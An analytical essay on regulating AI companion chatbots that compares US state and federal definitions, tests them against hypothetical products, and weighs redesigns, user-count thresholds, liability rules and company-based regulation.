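When Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat, teenagers asked on Reddit for alternatives, and small developers went there to recruit them. Dennis Colley, who runs an app called HereHaven, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism: "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." Minh Luong gained the first 10,000 users of another app, OpenCharacter, by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. Luong let users connect their own AI models, including ones that no longer had safeguards. Many of the sites the Bureau reviewed checked users' ages only with a tickbox.

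These accounts show that less guarded apps are easy to find, but not how many teenagers moved to them. The user numbers come from the developers, and OpenCharacter collected no data on age. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users, while Character.AI has millions.

China provided a larger test when its final rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The rules forbid companies to induce emotional dependence or to offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Several large companies restricted or withdrew user-created characters, while other services made adjustments and carried on. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 posts on the social network RedNote and about 3,400 comments and replies. Some users copied a companion's description and chat history to another service, and others quit. Some discussed rebuilding a companion with a model on their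 own computer, which takes equipment and skill, and one person who received this advice didn't own a computer.

Yuan and colleagues chose their sample to show the range of responses, not how common each one was. They also don't claim that the rules caused any particular withdrawal. Some users moved from Doubao, ByteDance's general-purpose assistant, to Maoxiang, the same company's more specialised companion app for role-play. Both apps operate under the same national rules, so these users didn't escape regulation by switching.

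Changes to ChatGPT have also led users to switch to other models, although these changes were OpenAI's decisions and not legal bans. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) describes interviewees who took their companions to Claude, Grok, Le Chat or Gemini, and one who used a local model. Most of them chose another well-known assistant, which isn't obviously riskier. Other users stayed and protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found relatively few accounts of switching among posts demanding GPT-4o's return, partly because many users didn't think their companion could exist on another company's model.

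Some restricted users keep using the products that bar them. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which surveyed 1,211 young people, found that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion.

A restriction can reduce harm even if some users move. Suppose a service seriously harms a share h of its young users, and an unguarded app harms a larger share k. If a share d of the excluded users move to the unguarded app and the rest stop, the restriction reduces harm when

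d × k < h.

If h is 2%, the service harms 20 of every 1,000 teenagers. If the other app harms 6% of its users and 200 of the teenagers move there, it harms 12 of them. If 500 move, it harms 30. The restriction therefore increases harm if more than a third of the users move. This calculation leaves out the comfort that some users lose and the distress of losing it. None of these studies estimates d or k, so the drug record is a reason to look for displacement, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

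### Would medical devices or consumer products be a better comparison?

Medical devices are a better comparison in several ways. A device can help most patients and injure a few, so regulators weigh benefits against risks instead of treating the product as contraband. Its maker is known, must report deaths and serious injuries, and may need new clearance before a significant change. Since 2022, American law has also let the FDA approve a plan for future changes, so a company can update its software within set limits. A similar system would suit chatbots, which change every few months.

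However, review before sale can delay useful products. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes a long-running complaint that stricter FDA reviews after 1962 caused a "drug lag", which kept useful treatments from patients. If the review of a chatbot took a year, its developer might replace the model before the review ended.

The comparison offers good ideas about what a regulator should require, but the bigger problem is deciding which systems the law covers. Coverage under medical device law depends largely on intended purpose, the test that general-purpose chatbots escape most easily.

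Consumer product safety law handles that problem better. The EU's 2023 regulation on general product safety covers items that consumers are likely to use, even if the maker didn't intend them for consumers. These items must be safe under reasonably foreseeable use, so a maker can't avoid the regulation just by saying that the product wasn't designed for companionship. It is less clear whether software sold on its own counts as an item.

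Baroness Kidron, a British peer who campaigns for children's rights online, told the Bureau that chatbots should face safety rules before sale "just like toys, cars, food and medicines". Such rules could also protect adults, unlike an age limit. Meetali Jain, whose organisation represented a bereaved mother in a suit against Character.AI, said the company's age limit "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently" (Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*). Lawsuits may help identify what the rules should cover. *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026) suggests that Florida's case against OpenAI points to alleged problems that lawmakers might address by statute.

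The Institute for Law & AI review warns that treating AI as a product can miss risks that arise during development, as well as effects on people's rights that are hard to classify as consumer harm. It is also hard to decide what counts as a defect in a companion chatbot. Inspectors can measure the lead in a toy's paint and compare it with a limit, but a chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking until two in the morning may be working exactly as its maker intended, and the person may be grateful for it.

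## Which definitions still work when the same products are tested against each?

Testing the definitions in chatbot laws against the same products makes them easier to compare. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, releases a copy for download, and six products use it.

The romantic app sells virtual partners that remember their users, ask about their feelings and discuss their private lives. The office assistant that comforts a divorced customer does the same with anyone who confides in it, although its maker sells it for work. A version of the assistant without memory retains nothing about the user between sessions. The tutor is instructed to stick to schoolwork, but a persistent pupil can get it to chat about anything. The social character, an affectionate persona inside a social network, behaves like the romantic app's partners. The home model is a downloaded copy that someone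 runs on a laptop and has told to act as a devoted partner.

The table applies five definitions to these products. The purpose test comes from the original version of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), a bill that would bar minors from AI companions. That version defined a companion as a chatbot that "is designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship, therapeutic communication or emotional interaction. A Senate committee has since replaced that wording with a behaviour test, but the original is still a good example of a definition based on purpose.

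| Product | GUARD Act, original | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Idaho and Nebraska | New York, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic app | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Assistant with memory | Probably not | Covered | Unclear | Covered | Covered |
| Assistant without memory | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not | Covered | Covered |
| Tutor | Probably not | Probably covered | Probably exempt | Probably exempt | Covered |
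| Social character | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Home model | Probably not | No clear operator | Probably not | No clear operator | No clear operator |

These results are predictions from the definitions' wording, because no court has yet applied any of them to a product. It is unclear whether Oregon's definition covers the assistant with memory, because a court could infer from the assistant's behaviour that someone "designed" it to simulate a relationship, or could require better proof. California's treatment of the version without memory depends on whether "multiple interactions" means several sessions or several messages.

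The tutor is a close case in California. SB 243's exception for work tools includes "productivity and analysis related to source information", so a tutor that only explained an assigned textbook might qualify. But the exception is for bots "used only for" the listed tasks, and a pupil who gets the tutor to discuss a breakup is using it for something else. In Nebraska, the best argument for exempting the tutor is an exclusion for narrow-topic tools, which Gluck and Fryc list in their summary of the state's original chatbot bill.

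A lawmaker might reasonably want to cover every hosted product except the tutor. By that measure, the Idaho and Nebraska definition's only mistake is leaving out the social character, and New York's is covering the tutor. The original GUARD Act leaves out both versions of the assistant. Leaving out the social character is more serious than covering the tutor, because a romantic character inside a social network could reach millions of teenagers without having to follow a suicide protocol, whereas a tutor is still useful if it has to avoid flattering its pupils.

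A law can also cover a product without protecting the user. New York's 2026 law covers the office assistant, but once the company has confirmed that the divorced customer is an adult, it may provide every feature on the banned list. Oregon's definition is easier to escape, but its crisis protocol protects users of any age. Comparing only the scope definitions would make New York's law look better for this customer than it is.

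Companies also have reason to complain about the differences between states. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children well. For example, Idaho's law covers the assistant without memory, but Oregon's probably doesn't. A company could build one product to satisfy the strictest state, but New York's legislature would then in effect set the rules for products used in Idaho.

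### The model on a laptop

None of the five definitions clearly works for the home model. The chatbot probably fits the California and New York definitions, but the duties fall on an operator, and it is hard to find one.

California defines an operator as a person who makes a "companion chatbot platform" available, meaning a platform that lets a user engage with companion chatbots. It's unclear whether a developer who posts a file of model parameters has done that. The maker of a free program that loads the file and opens a chat window is a more plausible operator, even if that person doesn't know the model exists. New York defines an operator as whoever "provides" the chatbot to a user. Someone who downloads a model and sets it up alone seems to be both provider and user.

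The original GUARD Act put duties on anyone who "owns, operates, or otherwise makes available" a chatbot to people in the United States. The committee's version covers anyone who makes one "publicly available to end consumers". Either version could cover a website that offers a model for download with a ready-made girlfriend persona. But an order against the website would affect only future downloads, because nobody can add a crisis message to the copies people already have.

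### What four redesigns achieve

The next table shows which products could escape by making a single change, and what would happen to the harm.

| Change | Products that escape | Does the harm go too? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the word "companion" from marketing | None clearly escapes any of the five definitions | No |
| Stop unprompted emotional questions | Romantic app, social character and assistant with memory escape Oregon's | Mostly no |
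| Remove memory between sessions | The same three probably escape Oregon's and might escape California's | Only if being remembered caused it |
| Move the bot inside a larger service | Romantic app and both assistants escape Idaho and Nebraska's | No |

Dropping the word "companion" from a product's website would do little to avoid the original GUARD Act's definition, which depended on what a chatbot "is designed" to do and didn't mention marketing. The change would remove only one piece of evidence about the design. That might help an assistant near the boundary, but it would hardly help the romantic app, whose personas and love scenes would still show what its maker intended. The app would also lose customers who search for a virtual girlfriend. The change would be more useful under New York's 2025 law, which exempts products according to how companies market them.

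Oregon's definition requires all three listed behaviours, so a developer can easily take a product out of it by removing unprompted questions. The product then escapes Oregon's other duties too. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes one that requires operators to take reasonable measures against messages of simulated loneliness or distress when a user wants to end a conversation. A romantic app could stop asking users how they feel and still beg them not to leave, because pleas that aren't questions wouldn't bring it back under the definition. General consumer protection law might still forbid this, but Oregon's chatbot law would no longer apply.

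Memory is harder to judge. The operator would have to remove all of it to escape Oregon's definition, because an app that deletes its notes after a month still keeps information from earlier sessions. Some users would become less attached, but others would save a summary of the relationship and paste it in each evening, as members of the Reddit community described earlier do with their partners' manner of speaking.

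The newer laws don't completely prevent this either. New York's twelve-hour limit on using a minor's personal information might not apply to a summary pasted in that evening, because the information is arguably new. California's SB 1119 requires memory to be off by default for children, but its definition of memory excludes information needed to "enable user preferences". A saved instruction to use a pet name might count as a preference, although the law's separate provision on romantic interest would limit what a chatbot could do with it.

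A company like Meta doesn't need to move its chatbot characters into a larger service, because they are already in one. A small romantic app would need to find a larger service willing to host its chatbot. It could instead add games and a photo feed to its own app and argue that the chatbot had become a feature, but a court could easily see that people still came for the chatbot. If moving a chatbot into a larger service succeeds, the harm to each user stays the same, and the total harm may grow because the larger service brings more users.

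None of the four changes exempts a product from New York's 2026 law, although stopping the questions and limiting memory bring it closer to compliance. The drawback is that the definition covers nearly every chatbot, so the legislature has to get the list of banned features right. The Associated Press reported Gluck's view that other states could adopt either New York's or California's approach when their legislatures meet in 2027, so they may copy any mistakes in New York's list.

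### How the Senate committee rewrote the GUARD Act

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The version it sent to the full Senate, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), strikes out all of the original text, including the purpose test.

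Under the new definition, a chatbot is a companion if it does either of two things while simulating "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user. The first is persistently expressing affection or engaging with the user's emotional disclosures. The second is presenting a persistent persona and holding itself out as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

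This definition is much harder to design around. The romantic app and the social character qualify under either part. The office assistant qualifies when it responds with comfort to the customer's talk of the divorce, whether or not it asked first. Changing the marketing or moving the assistant into an email program makes no difference. Removing its memory might take it outside the definition if a court reads "sustained" as applying to emotional interaction as well as to relationships.

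The rewritten bill has a different problem, because it doesn't make clear whether a chatbot that behaves like a companion with some users counts as one for everyone or only in those conversations. Almost any general-purpose chatbot engages with emotional disclosures from some of its users, and the bill bars minors from every companion. If one user's conversations make the whole product a companion, a seventeen-year-old can't use it for homework. If only those conversations count, the company has to detect them and stop them as they happen.

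Under either reading, a company could protect itself by having the assistant refuse to discuss feelings with anyone who might be a minor. That would probably reduce dependence, but the assistant might also refuse to help a child who mentioned being hit at home. SB 1119 addresses this by stating that its list of conduct to prevent does not stop a chatbot from giving children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying.

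The committee did narrow another part of the bill, which originally would have made every AI chatbot user open an account and prove their age. The new version requires this only of companion users. That helps people who use narrow tools, but it also makes the companion definition more important, because it now determines who has to show identification.

### Exceptions for bots that cannot change the subject

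When an exception is based on a product's stated purpose, whether the product qualifies depends largely on how its maker describes it. Under New York's 2026 law and both versions of the GUARD Act, the test is instead whether a bot can leave its topic, so the maker of the office assistant can't get an exemption by calling it a productivity tool.

The GUARD Act excludes a bot whose replies are "limited to contextualized replies" and that cannot respond on "a range of topics" outside a narrow purpose. Any narrow purpose qualifies, including tutoring, and a tutor that occasionally discussed football might still be excluded. New York requires some tools to be unable to respond on "topics outside of the specified purpose", which seems to allow no digressions, and its list of purposes doesn't include education.

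Besides the doubt about whether a general-purpose model is ever truly "unable" to leave its topic, New York's wording creates a safety problem. If a pupil tells the tutor they want to die and it replies with a helpline number, it has responded on a topic outside schoolwork. Read literally, the wording would count that against a company claiming one of the law's exceptions. The legally safest reply would be that the tutor can only help with algebra. A drafter could fix this by stating that crisis referrals don't count as leaving the topic.

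### Foreseeable capability

Connecticut bans offering minors a bot whose capacity for harmful interactions is "reasonably foreseeable," so developers cannot escape the ban by saying they never meant to build a companion. None of the four redesigns helps them much either, because a model can still produce the forbidden conversation after its developer changes the marketing or removes the model's memory.

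For the same reason, the rule does not distinguish the products well. The tutor and the romantic app run on the same model, and each can do nearly anything the other can. Tobey and colleagues note that Connecticut's list of harmful interactions includes offering mental health services, outside narrowly defined exceptions. A tutor that calmed a pupil before an exam might come close to offering such a service.

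Governor Newsom vetoed a similar California bill, AB 1064, for fear that minors would lose access to chatbots altogether. Minors in Connecticut could lose access too, because testing cannot rule out harmful conversations, and a company that finds one would struggle to argue that the next was unforeseeable. Ambrose also opposes cutting children off from useful tools and argues that safeguards should address documented harms.

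A court could soften the rule by reading "reasonably" to mean that a failure is foreseeable only when competent testing would have revealed it. A careful company could then keep serving minors, and Connecticut's law would work much like California's requirement of reasonable measures. But companies won't know whether courts will read the word that way until someone sues.

The vetoed bill's supporters moved towards that kind of duty. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), AB 1064's sponsor, Common Sense Media, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. The two dropped the measure after other child-safety groups criticised both its content and the attempt to bypass the legislature. SB 1119 built on the measure's framework of risk assessments, parental controls and audits. OpenAI supported the resulting law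 because, Lecher reports, it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". Advocates may have compromised because the veto left them little choice, so the compromise doesn't show that they had come to prefer a lighter rule.

### Counting users

Another proposal is to regulate only widely used chatbots. According to Gluck and Fryc, Utah's HB 286 and Nebraska's LB 1083 cover chatbots that give human-like responses, that minors are likely to use, and that have at least a million monthly users. Utah was not among the twelve states with companion chatbot laws by September 2026, and Nebraska enacted a different bill.

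A user count is usually harder to escape than a list of behaviours, because a company that sheds users loses the profit they bring, which makes L large in the inequality for avoidance, R + L < C. It would make no sense for a company to cut its audience from five million to 900,000 to avoid writing a crisis protocol. A user count also gives small developers time to find out whether anyone wants their product before they pay for lawyers.

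But the number of users doesn't measure how badly a product harms them. The one-person companion app Seewa AI had nearly 400 users, so it would take about 2,500 apps of that size to reach the threshold. Suppose a romantic app with 900,000 monthly users seriously harms 2% of them, and a general assistant with five million harms 0.1%. The app would harm 18,000 people and the assistant 5,000, but the definition would cover only the assistant. These rates are invented, but a specialised companion app could plausibly have the higher one.

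The threshold also gives companies a reason to divide their products. An operator with two million users could run three apps under different names, each with fewer than 700,000. A legislature could prevent this by counting the users of all affiliated products together, though the total would be hard to calculate because some people would use more than one.

### Letting officials add to the list

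New York's law lets the attorney general ban design features that aren't on its list if they simulate companionship or an interpersonal relationship, or are deceptive to minors. The ban can therefore be extended when companies find new ways to simulate a relationship. If the romantic app replaced its questions with a nightly voice message in which the partner sighs and says it has been a long day, the attorney general could ban that too. This should take less time than passing another statute, and the company couldn't escape the ban just because the legislature never mentioned voice messages.

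Emergency scheduling gave American drug officials a similar power, but they still lagged behind the chemists because they had to find each substitute before they could name it. New York's attorney general will have the same difficulty, although the ban can describe a type of feature instead of a single product. The attorney general can add banned features, but this power doesn't give the home model an operator or expressly allow officials to narrow the exceptions.

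Companies will object that the official who writes the new ban is also the one who sues them for breaking it. They would have a stronger case if a regulation took effect immediately, leaving them no time to retrain a model. They may also have a constitutional objection, because courts that treat a chatbot's replies as speech may be less willing to let one official decide which kinds of friendly conversation are unlawful. Requiring public comment and a few months' notice would address the timing objection but not the constitutional one.

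### Companies built to limit liability

A company can accept that the law applies and still avoid paying most of a penalty. Suppose a parent company owns the romantic app's software and brand, and a subsidiary with $50,000 in the bank runs the service. The subsidiary passes its profits to the parent as licence fees. If a court orders the subsidiary to pay $2.5 million, the state recovers 2% of it, and the parent can start another subsidiary.

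Under New York's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), a court must make affiliated companies jointly liable if it finds that they took steps in building their corporate structure to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that the structure interferes with the state's ability to recover money. The state can then collect the full amount from any of them. The law also voids contract terms that waive liability or shift it to users, so an operator couldn't use its terms of service to make parents responsible.

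The first of the two findings will be difficult to prove. Limiting liability is an ordinary reason for forming a company, and a business can usually give other reasons for having subsidiaries, such as tax or foreign investors. The state would need something like an email in which a manager recommends moving the app into an empty company before the law takes effect. A looser test would be easier to use, but it could make an investor with no control over the chatbot pay for its faults.

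The clause does not help when the whole group is short of money, as Character.AI's parent was when it filed for bankruptcy. It also does not cover an unaffiliated developer that only licenses its model to the app. The law defines a "responsible party" to include any individual who controls an operator's compliance, which seems to cover executives. However, the definition probably has no effect, because none of the law's duties or penalties uses the term.

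### Regulating the company instead of the model

A more thorough fix is to apply the law to the company instead of defining each product. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace about the most powerful AI systems, not companions. Under their proposal, a law would cover a developer based on facts about the company, such as how much it spends on AI research, instead of covering each model above a compute threshold.

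For companion chatbots, such a law might cover any company with annual revenue above $500 million that offers a conversational AI product to the public. None of the four redesigns would exempt the company. It would have the same duties whether it called the assistant a companion or a productivity tool, and whether people found it in its own app or inside their email. A company also can't cheaply give up revenue to escape the law. For the same reason, public trading of shares made a better dividing line in American tax law than a list of corporate characteristics.

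California already does a little of this. SB 1119 delays its audits for operators below the $500 million threshold. Its two-hour daily limit for children counts time spent with all "companion chatbots under the operator's control", so a company can't give a child more time by moving them from its assistant to its role-play app. A company may also write one risk assessment for a comparable set of chatbots, which saves work when several products share a model.

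Many of the riskiest companion products come from small companies, so a revenue test would cover Google but miss Seewa AI and most specialised romantic apps. If the large companies became more cautious as a result, some of their users might move to the apps the law didn't cover. Regulating companies by size makes more sense for frontier models, because training one costs so much that a small firm can rarely do it, whereas anyone can build a companion on someone else's model in a few weeks.

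Legislators could cover the small apps indirectly by making a large developer responsible for how its customers use its model. That would change the policy in states such as Nebraska, which protect developers when another company builds an unlawful chatbot. It would also require the developer to monitor private conversations on products it doesn't run, and it wouldn't help with a model people had already downloaded.

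A company-based law also needs some definition of the product, or a duty to prevent flattery would apply to a bank's spreadsheet software. The definition can be broad and simple, because only a few companies with large legal departments have to apply it. But each company's limit covers only its own products, so under California's rule, a teenager who uses chatbots from three companies can still spend six hours a day talking to them.
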